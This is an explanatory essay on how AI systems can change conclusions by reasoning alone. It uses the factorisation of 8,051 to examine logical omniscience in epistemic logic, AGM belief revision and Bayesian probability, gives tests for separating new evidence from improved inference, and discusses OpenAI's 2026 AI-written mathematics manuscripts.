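# Belief change without new inputs in AI systems: reasoning, self-improvement and logical omniscience

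## How a conclusion can change when nothing new is observed

People often change their minds just by thinking. An accountant may add up the same column of figures twice and get a different total the second time. AI systems also change their conclusions in this way. The best-known theories of rational belief have trouble describing such changes because they explain how an agent should respond to new information, and assume that it has already worked out everything that follows from the information it has.

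Suppose someone asks an AI system whether 8,051 is prime. The system first answers "perhaps", then starts dividing. If 8,051 is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is a little under 90, so the system needs to try only the 24 primes up to 89. The first 22 all leave a remainder. The 23rd is 83, and 83 × 97 = 8,051, so the system now answers "no".

Between the two answers, the system was told nothing, ran no experiment and looked nothing up. It had the rules of arithmetic that determine the answer from the start. This is improved inference, a change of conclusion that comes from further computation on information the system already has. New evidence, by contrast, is information about the world that the system's data and internal state did not already determine.

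### Credences, worlds and the rule for evidence

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as "8,051 is prime." To believe a proposition is to take it as true. People are surer of some things than of others, so philosophers also speak of credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) suggests that, before any test of divisibility, a reasonable credence that a large number N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, because about that fraction of the numbers near N are prime. The natural logarithm of 8,051 is about 9, so the system's "perhaps" might stand for a credence of about 0.11 that 8,051 is prime. Once the system has found the factor 83, its credence should be 0.

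Working mathematicians have credences of this sort about much harder questions. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional shapes are really spheres. Morgan says that experts did not agree on whether it was true until William Thurston formulated a broader conjecture that included it. They then came to believe both, although Thurston's work did not bear directly on the Poincaré conjecture.

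A proposition is a logical consequence of others if it cannot be false while they are all true. For example, the claim that 83 is a factor of 8,051 is a consequence of the rules of arithmetic, so anyone who accepts the rules is committed to it, even if they have never done the division.

Theories of credence usually represent uncertainty with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. An uncertain agent spreads its credence over the worlds that its information leaves open, and a proposition corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. This works well for a coin under a cup, which shows heads in some of the open worlds and tails in others, but badly for the question of whether 8,051 is prime, because 83 × 97 equals 8,051 in every world and so there is no world in which the number is prime. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* draws the same contrast. Air currents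 and muscle movements may have settled a coin toss in favour of heads, yet anyone can imagine tails, whereas a world with different arithmetic is much harder to imagine.

The Bayesian rule for changing credences is conditionalization. After an agent learns E, its new credence in H equals its old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

In a simple example, a sealed envelope contains one of the ten numbers from 8,050 to 8,059, each equally likely, and H is the proposition that the number is prime. Two of the ten are prime (8,053 and 8,059), so the credence in H starts at 0.2. Someone then holds the envelope up to the light and reports that the last digit is odd. Five of the ten numbers are odd, including both primes, so the rule gives a new credence of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The credence rises because the report rules out the worlds in which the number is even,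 and worlds with a prime make up a larger share of those that remain.

Only an agent that has already sorted the ten numbers, including 8,051, into primes and composites can start the sum from 0.2. Bloom and Demski make the general point that a Bayesian agent has to know what a hypothesis implies to judge how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. Probability theory normally assumes that the agent knows this. The assumption is called logical omniscience, and it means that an agent believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of its beliefs. If a logically omniscient agent opened the envelope and read "8,051", its credence in H would drop to 0 at once.

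The system in the example was given the number and still needed twenty-three divisions. It faced logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts. Yuan's own example is the digit of π at position 10^100. No one has the computing power to find it, so it is natural to give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 0.1, even though the digit is not random. Yuan points out that a reasoner's beliefs about such facts can change merely because it has thought a bit longer and proved more, and that updating by Bayes' theorem does not capture this.

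### Three routes to a new answer

An AI system can arrive at a new answer without observation in at least three ways, which differ in what the change leaves behind.

The most familiar is reasoning within a single session. A language model produces text piece by piece, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The weights stay fixed while the model answers a question, but each new piece of text also depends on the text before it. The model can therefore reach a different answer by first writing out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought. For 8,051 this might consist of the failed divisions followed by 83 × 97, and once the model has written that line, it is far more likely to answer "no". If the same model is asked the same question in a new session, without the earlier text, it starts again from "perhaps".

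Self-training, which is further training of a model on problems, answers or judgements it produced itself, makes the gain last because it changes the weights. A model trained on its own finished factorisations might answer "no" to 8,051 without writing out any working. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early system of this type, which wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The researchers collected statements of varying difficulty without their proofs, and at first the system could prove only a few. They added each proof it found to its training data, and after eight rounds it was much stronger. It solved 41.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of high-school olympiad problems, compared with a previous best of 29.3%.

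Nobody gave the system those proofs, but people chose the statements, and Lean accepted some attempts and rejected others. Lean's verdicts might count as new evidence, so this case is less clear than that of 8,051, where the system did the division itself.

A system could also rewrite its own reasoning procedure. Suppose it has access to its own program and replaces trial division with a search for two squares whose difference is 8,051. The first square above 8,051 is 90² = 8,100, which exceeds it by 49, or 7². So 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97, and a single subtraction has replaced twenty-three divisions. The system has changed how it reasons from premises to conclusions without learning anything more about the number from outside. A faulty method can do more damage than a mistake in one division, because it can spoil every answer the system reaches with it rather than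 just one. When the system considers the change, it has only its old method for judging the new one.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Many of the problems had been open for years, and OpenAI says the model settled them by reasoning, much as the system in the example settled 8,051. People now have to decide how far to trust conclusions reached this way.

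OpenAI's account is hard to check. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat that claim as unverified until others can run the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes one line, which instructs the model to produce a full solution even if the problem is "open". That line may itself give the model a little information, since it suggests that a solution is within reach. Without the full prompts, outsiders cannot tell how much else the model received along with the questions.

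About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to the repository figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave at the end of November. OpenAI promised to add more, so the count may have grown since. The other results rest on ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. The first error came to light after a day. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on it; it also revised fourteen more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. According to thezvi, the three came from the group without Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the mistake,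 while Infobae credits outside experts. The model had reasoned at length and still reached conclusions that its arguments did not support, which shows that more computation does not guarantee a better answer.

A Lean proof removes most of the worry about slips of that sort, but someone still has to check that the Lean code and the paper make the same claim. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's. In late November OpenAI published another manuscript, on the fastest possible way to multiply large grids of numbers. *OpenAI заявила,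 что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that its Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, while the paper's claim also allows division. No independent check of that proof had appeared at the time.

Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. International Business Times reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, although Engadget said they had confirmed the results. Press coverage up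 to the end of November mentions withdrawals and repairs but no independent check of the whole collection.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, is among the results with a Lean proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, written the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) said he was fairly sure of the proof, although humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the collection yet. The model reached its answer by computation, whereas Aaronson had learned a new fact about the world: a computer had accepted a certain piece of code. An ordinary Bayesian can treat that fact as evidence.

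### Belief, evidence and the choice of model

It is unclear whether the system changed a belief or recovered one it already had when it went from "perhaps" to "no". It accepted the rules of arithmetic throughout, and they imply that 83 is a factor, so one could argue that it believed the answer all along and only had to retrieve it. One could equally argue that a system that answers "perhaps" does not yet believe "no".

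If this is belief change, it resembles learning from evidence in that the system could not have predicted which division would succeed, just as a chemist can't be sure how an experiment will turn out. It differs in that the experiment could have had another result, while 83 × 97 has only one possible value.

An AI system can be modelled as an idealised agent or a bounded agent. An idealised agent is a theoretical reasoner free of some or all limits on time, memory and computing power, and theorists use it as a standard or as a model of real reasoners. A bounded agent works under those limits, so even a single division takes time and computing power.

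## Why the standard theories of belief leave no room for reasoning

The system that answered "perhaps" and then "no" about 8,051 is a bounded agent, but most formal work on belief describes idealised agents. Epistemic logic represents an agent's beliefs with a set of possible worlds, the AGM theory of belief revision with a set of sentences, and Bayesian probability with numbers. In all three, an agent that accepts the rules of arithmetic already believes that 8,051 is not prime, so it can't change that belief by doing twenty-three divisions.

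### Epistemic logic

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave it its modern form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In his account, an agent believes a proposition exactly when it is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard that she can't see. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of hen and dog. The clucking rules out the two worlds without a hen. Zoe believes there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one. Only one of those worlds contains a dog, so she has no belief about whether there is a dog. If she looks over the fence, she can rule out one of the two worlds and find out.

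Logical omniscience follows because a logical truth, such as "there is a dog in the yard or there isn't", is true in every possible world. It is therefore true in every world Zoe considers possible, so she believes it. The same goes for a logical truth whose shortest proof is ten thousand lines long.

Suppose Zoe believes A, and B is a logical consequence of A. Then A is true in every world she considers possible. No world makes A true and B false, so B is also true in all those worlds, and she believes B. If A is the rules of arithmetic and B is "8,051 is not prime", an agent that believes A already believes B before doing any division, so finding the factor 83 rules out no worlds.

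Hintikka himself wrote that we can't infer that someone knows q just because q follows from something they know, since they may not see the connection. His first response was to keep the logic but change the vocabulary, calling q "defensible" given what the person knows and its denial "indefensible". Critics objected that "indefensible" sounds like a rebuke, although the person's only failing is a limited capacity to reason. The new terms also don't capture what changes when someone finds by division that 8,051 isn't prime, because the claim that it is prime was already indefensible before they started.

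### The AGM theory of belief revision

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM theory, which concerns an agent that learns something that conflicts with its beliefs and has to decide what to give up. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey written for AI researchers, describes it as the dominant approach to belief revision.

The theory starts with an operation, Cn, that returns all the logical consequences of a set of sentences. A belief set K is closed under consequence, meaning that it contains all its own logical consequences, so K = Cn(K). The definition therefore assumes logical omniscience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls an unrealistic but useful idealisation.

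An agent can change a belief set in three ways:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences to stop the remainder from implying it.
- Revision, written K * p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. The usual definition is K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". The agent first makes room for p and then adds it.

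Almeida and Casals adapt a textbook example in which an agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. Its belief set therefore contains "Massaguassú is in Portugal", whether or not the agent has ever put the three beliefs together. The agent then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. It has to give up "Massaguassú is in Portugal" and also at least one of the three original beliefs, perhaps that John and Pedro are compatriots, because together those three still imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Logic alone does not determine which one to drop, so the theory also needs a ranking of beliefs by how much the agent would lose in giving them up.

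This works well for news about Massaguassú. For a tautology t, which is a sentence true purely because of its logical form, revision does nothing. Suppose K is consistent. Then K does not contain ¬t, which is a contradiction. One of the theory's conditions on revision, called Vacuity, is that when K does not contain ¬p, revising by p is the same as expanding by p. So K * t = K + t. But t follows from no premises at all, which means that K contains it already, and adding it again makes no difference:

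K * t = K + t = Cn(K ∪ {t}) = Cn(K) = K

The same argument applies to any sentence that a consistent belief set already contains. "8,051 is not prime" follows from the rules of arithmetic, though it is not a tautology. If an agent accepts those rules, its belief set already contains the sentence, so revising by it after doing the division does not change its belief set. The agent also cannot start out undecided about whether 8,051 is prime unless it gives up some of the arithmetic.

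AGM operations also need an input. Each takes a belief set and a sentence and returns a new belief set, without explicitly representing time. An agent that only thinks supplies no sentence, so the theory has no operation for its reasoning. Yet revision itself can take a lot of reasoning. Almeida and Casals report that the task is in general co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and conclude that exact revision is infeasible for large applications.

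### Undiscovered contradictions

Suppose the system has also copied the sentence p, "8,051 is prime", from a faulty table of primes. The rules of arithmetic imply ¬p, so the system's belief set contains both p and ¬p. Take any other sentence q, such as "Lisbon is in Brazil". The sentence p implies "p or q", which together with ¬p implies q. The belief set is closed, so it contains q. Since q could have been any sentence, the set contains every sentence in the language.

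A real system with one bad entry in a table would still answer most questions sensibly. It might work for months before it divided 8,051 by 83, noticed a contradiction and corrected the table. AGM cannot represent the moment when the system notices the contradiction, because the belief set already contains every sentence and noticing adds nothing to it.

AGM can represent a repair, because revising by any consistent sentence must produce a consistent set, even from an inconsistent start. (That is why the result about tautologies holds only for consistent sets.) But all inconsistent belief sets are the same set. Once the table has made the system's beliefs inconsistent, nothing in the set distinguishes the entry the system copied from the arithmetic it relies on, or either from "Lisbon is in Brazil". Belief bases, which list only the sentences an agent explicitly holds, keep these distinctions.

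Hintikka's theory has a similar problem. If an agent's beliefs contradict each other, no possible world is compatible with them. Every proposition is then vacuously true in all compatible worlds, so on this theory the agent believes everything.

### Bayesian probability

Bayesians require credences to obey the laws of probability. Dogramaci (2018) states the usual axioms: every logical truth has probability 1, no proposition has a negative probability, and the probability that one of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities.

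Let L be a logical truth and H any other proposition. P(L) = 1, so P(not L) = 0, and P(H and not L) must also be 0. All the probability of H therefore lies in the cases where L is true, which means that P(H and L) = P(H). Conditionalizing on L gives

P(H | L) = P(H and L) / P(L) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

Learning a logical truth L changes no credences, because L already has probability 1. Another rule for changing credences would not help. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience* treats conditionalization as only one of several possible ways to change rational beliefs, but credences that obey the probability axioms give L probability 1 before and after any change.

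Let A be the rules of arithmetic and B the proposition that 8,051 is not prime. B is true whenever A is, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which cannot be less than P(A). Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, call the principle that a proposition's consequences never have lower credence than the proposition itself Classical Preservation. The system is certain of the rules, so P(A) = 1. P(B) must then also be 1, and the credence that 8,051 is prime must be 0 from the start.

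The system's initial credence of about 0.11 therefore breaks the laws of probability. Bayesian theory treats reading the number and working out its factors as a single event.

In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) describes a first-year student checking whether Peirce's Law, (((p → q) → p) → p), is a logical truth, where the arrow means "if … then". The student draws up a table with a row for each of the four ways in which p and q can be true or false, and works through it one row at a time. The formula comes out true in every row. Pettigrew thinks it clearly reasonable for the student to be unsure at first and to grow more certain with each row, but the probability axioms require the student to be certain before starting the table.

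### The components of logical omniscience

Pettigrew distinguishes several requirements that are called logical omniscience. An agent must believe every logical truth, believe every consequence of its beliefs, and treat logically equivalent sentences alike. Theorists usually want the agent's beliefs to be consistent as well. The three theories impose these requirements in different ways.

| Requirement | Epistemic logic | AGM | Bayesian probability |
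|---|---|---|---|
| Believe all logical truths | They are true in every open world | They follow from no premises, so every belief set contains them | They have credence 1 |
| Believe all consequences | They are true wherever the premises are | K = Cn(K) | A consequence has at least the credence of the proposition that implies it |
| Treat equivalent sentences alike | They are true in the same worlds | Revising by either gives the same result | They have equal credence |
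| Be consistent | Holds if at least one world is open | Holds after revision by any consistent sentence | A contradiction has credence 0 |

An agent that believes all the consequences of its beliefs also meets the requirements about logical truths and equivalent sentences, because logical truths follow from anything and equivalent sentences follow from each other. Even the requirement to treat equivalent sentences alike is demanding, because all logical truths are true in exactly the same worlds and are therefore equivalent. An agent that meets it and believes "it is raining or it isn't" must also believe Peirce's Law. Consistency is a separate requirement, because the set of all sentences is closed under consequence but inconsistent.

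The Bayesian version of closure is weaker than the other two when an agent is uncertain of its premises. If an agent has a credence of 0.99 in each of a hundred independent claims, its credence in their conjunction is only about 0.37, so it can be nearly sure of each claim and still doubt that they are all true. But in the case of 8,051 the system is certain of its premises, so the Bayesian version still requires it to be certain of everything that follows from them.

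*Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen, 2015) surveys several theories that try to make room for reasoning by relaxing different requirements. Kurt Konolige's 1984 model closes beliefs under a limited set of proof rules, so the agent misses any consequence those rules can't derive. In the same year, Hector Levesque replaced classical logic with a weaker one, in which an agent can believe p and "not p or q" without believing q. Moshe Vardi objected that Levesque's agents are still perfect reasoners in the weaker logic.

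Two Bayesian proposals weaken the demand for perfect reasoning, one too little and the other too much. Garber lets an agent be unsure whether one proposition entails another, but the agent must still be certain of every tautology, however complex, in the limited language of the problem at hand. Ian Hacking drops closure altogether, and Skipper and Bjerring object that his agents then need not show any logical ability at all.

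### Levi's reply: commitments rather than beliefs

The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s supplied much of the framework for AGM, kept closure but reinterpreted a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent fulfills that commitment. Olsson, in *Knowledge and Inquiry*, counts this distinction between commitment and performance among the four cornerstones of Levi's theory of knowledge.

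In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, Levi (1999) illustrates this with Jones, who fully believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, but he may not have worked this out. When he does, his commitments do not change, and he fulfils one more of them. Levi treats credences in the same way. On this view, the system was committed to "8,051 is not prime" from the start, and its divisions brought its performance into line with that commitment.

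This answers the complaint that the theories credit agents with superhuman powers. People take on commitments they haven't thought through, and it makes sense to hold them to the consequences. Levi accepts that nobody fulfils all their commitments, because memory and computing capacity are limited and emotions interfere. He compares a belief set to an equilibrium in economics, the state a system would reach if nothing interfered. His theory compares the equilibrium before new information with the one after it, and he says outright that it doesn't describe the path between them.

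A theory of how a system changes its mind by thinking needs to explain the steps between its old beliefs and its new ones. Klassen quotes Robert Stalnaker's objection that computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". Levi can reply that his agents are committed to every logical consequence of their beliefs, even if they don't know them all. But his theory then gives little guidance on how an agent should reason when it can't yet see what it is committed to. The agent can't measure how far its answer is from the right one without already knowing the right one. If its commitments contradict each other, it is committed to every sentence, which doesn't help it decide what to work out next.

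The system's progress on 8,051 shows that good reasoning can move a credence far from the one the system is committed to. After twenty-two failed divisions, it knows that the number has no prime factor up to 79. Only 225 numbers between 7,000 and 9,000 meet that condition, and 217 of them are prime, so a sensible credence that 8,051 is prime would by then have risen from 0.11 to about 0.96. The system was committed to a credence of 0 throughout those divisions, so it moved further from its commitment almost until the end, even though it reasoned well at every step.

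## Telling new evidence from improved inference

A system that divides 8,051 by 83 on its own has made an inference. If it sends the division to a calculator on another machine, the arithmetic is the same, but the answer comes from outside the system. We need a more exact definition of new evidence to say whether the system has received any.

A result is new evidence if it holds in some but not all of the possible worlds that contain the system in exactly its complete starting state. Yesterday's rainfall in Lisbon, for example, differs between these worlds. If a result holds in all of them, as 83 × 97 = 8,051 does, the system's starting state determines it, and a system that works it out has improved its inference.

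### Three tests

The definition doesn't settle what belongs to the system, or whether the route to a result matters. There are at least three ways to turn it into a test:

- **Boundary test.** A change of mind rests on new evidence if a signal entered the system from outside between the old conclusion and the new one.
- **Fixed-result test.** It rests on improved inference if someone who knew the system's complete state at the start, and had unlimited computing power, could have calculated the result.
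- **Omniscience test.** It rests on improved inference if a logically omniscient agent with the same data would not have changed its mind.

The boundary test is the easiest to apply, since an engineer can check a log of inputs. The other two depend on what an unlimited reasoner would have concluded, which may be impossible to work out.

A system's state includes its data, program and weights. The data are what people have told the system and what it has recorded. The program and weights determine how it will answer a question, even if the system has no description of them.

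### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to nine cases. In each case, the system consists of its hardware, program, weights, stored files and the text of the current session, and everything else counts as outside it.

| Case | Result | Boundary test | Fixed-result test | Omniscience test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to an outside calculator | 83 × 97 = 8,051 | Evidence | Inference | Inference |
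| Web search | 4 mm of rain fell in Lisbon yesterday | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| Simulation on the system's own hardware | A modelled bridge fails at 40 tonnes | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| Retrieval from memory | A stored report gives 4 mm of rain | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| Random sampling from hardware noise | The number drawn exposes 8,051 as composite | Inference | Evidence | Inference |
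| Asking an identical copy of oneself | 8,051 is not prime | Evidence | Inference | Inference |
| Proof accepted on testimony | A theorem is true | Evidence | Inference | Inference |
| Model reading its own chain of thought | 8,051 is not prime | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| Self-test on practice problems | The system gets 5% of them wrong | Inference | Inference | Evidence |

Only the boundary test classifies the calculator, the copy and the testimony as evidence. In each case the message carries two pieces of information. The calculator might have been broken, so the system's state does not determine what the calculator will display. A logically omniscient agent that saw "8,051" would therefore learn that the calculator works, but nothing about the product. The same message can be evidence about the calculator and a substitute for inference about the number. The computer check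 that Aaronson relied on for the Unique Games Conjecture also plays both roles.

A web search can count as new evidence or as improved inference, depending on what the system looks up. All three tests classify looking up the weather as new evidence, but looking up whether 8,051 is prime is like the calculator case.

Running the simulation counts as inference only if its result is taken to be about the model. Whether the real bridge would fail at 40 tonnes depends on how well the model matches the bridge, and the system can't learn this by running the simulation again.

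The fixed-result test gives a different result from the other two when a system samples at random. Fermat's little theorem implies that if 8,051 were prime, every whole number from 1 to 8,050, raised to the power 8,050 and divided by 8,051, would leave a remainder of 1. Only 4 of them do, so a system that tests one at random will almost certainly discover that 8,051 is composite. If it picks the number using electrical noise in its own circuits, no signal has crossed its boundary, but its starting state did not determine the pick. An omniscient agent could not have predicted the pick any better, but it would not change its mind about 8,051 after seeing it.

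Most AI systems instead sample with pseudorandom number generators, programs that turn a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that models do this when they produce synthetic training data. Anyone with the seed could calculate every pick in advance, so the process is deterministic and counts as inference under the fixed-result test.

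In the self-test, the system factorises a thousand numbers quickly, checks the results by a slower method and finds fifty mistakes. Its weights and program already determined how many mistakes it would make, but a logically omniscient agent with the system's data would not have known the number, because the data don't describe the weights.

### Where the system ends

If engineers build the calculator into the system's own chip, the boundary test classifies the calculator's answer as inference instead of evidence, although the arithmetic is the same. The other two tests give the same results either way, because the product doesn't depend on where it is calculated.

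Memory cases depend more on where one draws the system's boundary. If the file store counts as a separate database rather than as part of the system, all three verdicts change. The rainfall report now comes from outside, the rest of the system's state does not determine it, and an omniscient agent without the report could not derive it. A fact about the weather has to be stored somewhere, so whether it is new to the system depends on whether the system includes that place.

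This choice also determines how to classify a language model's own text. The user's question and the model's own working both reach the weights as parts of a single sequence. The chain of thought is outside input if the system is just the weights, but not if the system includes the session's text.

The wider boundary makes more sense for judging belief, since under the narrow one the model can count the same information twice. If it writes "8,051 is probably prime" as a guess and then treats that line as a report supporting the guess, it is using the guess as evidence for itself. A search result in the same text may be real evidence, so a reader has to keep track of where each line came from.

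The model's own text can still be useful without being evidence. Finzi and colleagues note that a model can do only a fixed depth of computation in one pass, while a chain of thought makes the depth variable. Once the model has written "83 × 97 = 8,051", the next pass can start from that line instead of finding the factors itself.

### Observation and access

The logician Johan van Benthem distinguishes observation from inference by their effects on the agent rather than by how the information arrives. In *Merging Observation and Access in Dynamic Logic* (van Benthem, 2008), he considers an agent that knows nothing about two propositions, A and B, so four combinations of true and false are open. Learning "A or B" rules out one combination, and then learning "not A" rules out two more. B is true in the only combination left, so the agent rules out nothing when it concludes B. Epistemic logic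 has the same difficulty with the factor 83.

Van Benthem's remedy pairs each world with an access set, which contains the sentences explicitly available to the agent. Observation removes worlds, while inference keeps the same worlds and adds a sentence to the access set, in this case B. Velázquez-Quesada's *Inference and Update* similarly describes inference as uncovering what is implicit in the information an agent already has, whereas an update can bring in information the agent didn't have even implicitly.

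An agent can also observe something without gaining access to the information it carries. In van Benthem's example, Isolde may see a pirate ship land without seeing *that* it is a pirate ship. Likewise, a security system might store a photograph of a car on Monday and read the number plate in it on Tuesday. The photograph rules out possible worlds on Monday, but the system gains access to the number only on Tuesday. An engineer who checked only Tuesday's inputs would find nothing about the car and might conclude that the system had worked out the number by logic alone.

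In the basic version of this framework, the access set can contain only plain factual sentences. This rules out sentences such as "q is true but you don't know it", which become false once the agent learns q. But it also rules out all other sentences about the agent's own knowledge, so this version can't represent an agent that realises it doesn't know something.

### A conclusion as evidence about the reasoner

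A system's conclusion can show how well it is reasoning. If it multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,050, it must have made a mistake, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning "higher-order evidence", to distinguish it from evidence that bears directly on the question.

Suppose the self-test has shown that the system's verdicts on numbers of this size are right 95% of the time, whether the number is prime or composite. Its credence that 8,051 is prime starts at 0.11. It then reaches the verdict "composite" and treats that verdict like the reading of an instrument:

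P(prime | verdict) = (0.11 × 0.05) / (0.11 × 0.05 + 0.89 × 0.95) ≈ 0.006

An engineer now reports that a memory fault made the system's verdicts that morning no better than coin flips. The 0.05 and the 0.95 both become 0.5, and the credence returns to 0.11. The engineer said nothing about 8,051, and the system's division was in fact correct. (The evidence here is the event of reaching a verdict, whereas Garber treats the logical fact itself as something an agent can learn.)

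The system could multiply 83 by 97 again, but a long proof is harder to recheck. Skipper's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* describes Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician who writes a flawless proof that L is a logical truth. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning while she was writing it. The philosopher David Christensen argues that she should become less confident in L. Otherwise, she would be assuming that the report about the drug was misleading, although she has no independent reason to think she is immune.

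Skipper extends the argument to a Dr. Smart who never makes mistakes. She could ignore the report if she were rationally certain that she was infallible. But how reliable a reasoner is, and whether a drug affects her, are empirical questions, and even a perfect reasoner can have misleading evidence about them. He concludes that ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience.

Declan Smithies holds that every agent has the strongest possible justification for believing any logical truth, and that higher-order evidence only prevents fallible agents from using it properly. An infallible Dr. Smart should therefore conclude that her proof is probably flawed but that L is certainly true. Skipper replies that she would have to regard herself as irrationally lucky. He also objects that Smithies credits fallible agents with a justification they could not use even in principle. Some philosophers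 reject the whole argument because they hold that higher-order evidence never changes what one should believe.

The report is not evidence about L under the omniscience test, because a logically omniscient agent keeps its credence in L at 1 whatever it hears about drugs. If Skipper is right, an ideally rational agent would respond to the report, and the test misses one way outside information should change a belief about logic. For AI systems, I find the test most useful when the question is only about an object, such as a number, and least useful when the system's own reliability is in doubt.

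### Disagreement without different information

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesians with the same prior credences must hold equal opinions if each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A difference in what they know therefore can't explain a lasting disagreement between them. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, illustrate the reasoning with John and Mary, who see the same car speed away and form different impressions of it. Each should treat the other's opinion as a summary of what the other saw, and their estimates should converge as they trade opinions.

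Aumann's agents have unlimited computing power. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, considers agents who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the calculations. They agree that their estimates meet certain consistency conditions that are easy to check. Suppose John still thinks the car is five years old, Mary still thinks it is three, and both know this. Hanson proves that they can agree to disagree like this only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

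An average error is taken over all possible states of the world, so it is the same whichever state is actual. John and Mary could in principle calculate it without any private information, including what they saw through the window. Their disagreement about the car therefore comes with a disagreement about average error, which different information can't explain. Hanson takes this to suggest that information is not the fundamental cause of their disagreement.

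The result may not apply to real reasoners, because they may violate its consistency conditions or start from different priors. Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that theorists don't agree on which differences in priors are rational. Still, the result weakens the inference that when two systems disagree, one has seen something the other hasn't. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson answers a related worry about Aumann's theorem by showing that agents can reach agreement in a conversation of reasonable length, using calculations they can perform efficiently.

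A person's estimate depends partly on their mental context, such as their recent thoughts and the assumptions they happened to choose. Cowen and Hanson conclude that people who don't know which context is most reliable should prefer an average over many contexts to the estimate from a single one. The same applies to two copies of a model that have the same data but different random picks, so a second copy's answer can be worth having even though it adds no new data. Averaging won't remove a systematic error that the copies share.

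### The data-processing inequality

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to measure what a calculation adds. The entropy of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), is the uncertainty about it in bits. The mutual information between X and some data Y is the amount by which the data reduce that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

In the earlier example, an envelope contains a number from 8,050 to 8,059. Let Y be the number and X be whether it is prime. The credence that it is prime starts at 0.2, so H(X) is about 0.72 bits. Y determines X, so I(X; Y) is also about 0.72 bits.

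Now let f be any procedure that someone applies to the number. The data-processing inequality puts a ceiling on the outcome:

I(X; f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y)

If f reports only whether the number is odd, its output has about 0.24 bits of information about X, because it discards everything else about the number. If f factorises the number and reports "prime" or "composite", the output has 0.72 bits, exactly as much as the number itself. By this measure, the system's twenty-three divisions add no information about X. Random choices unrelated to X don't add any either, because the inequality also covers procedures that use them.

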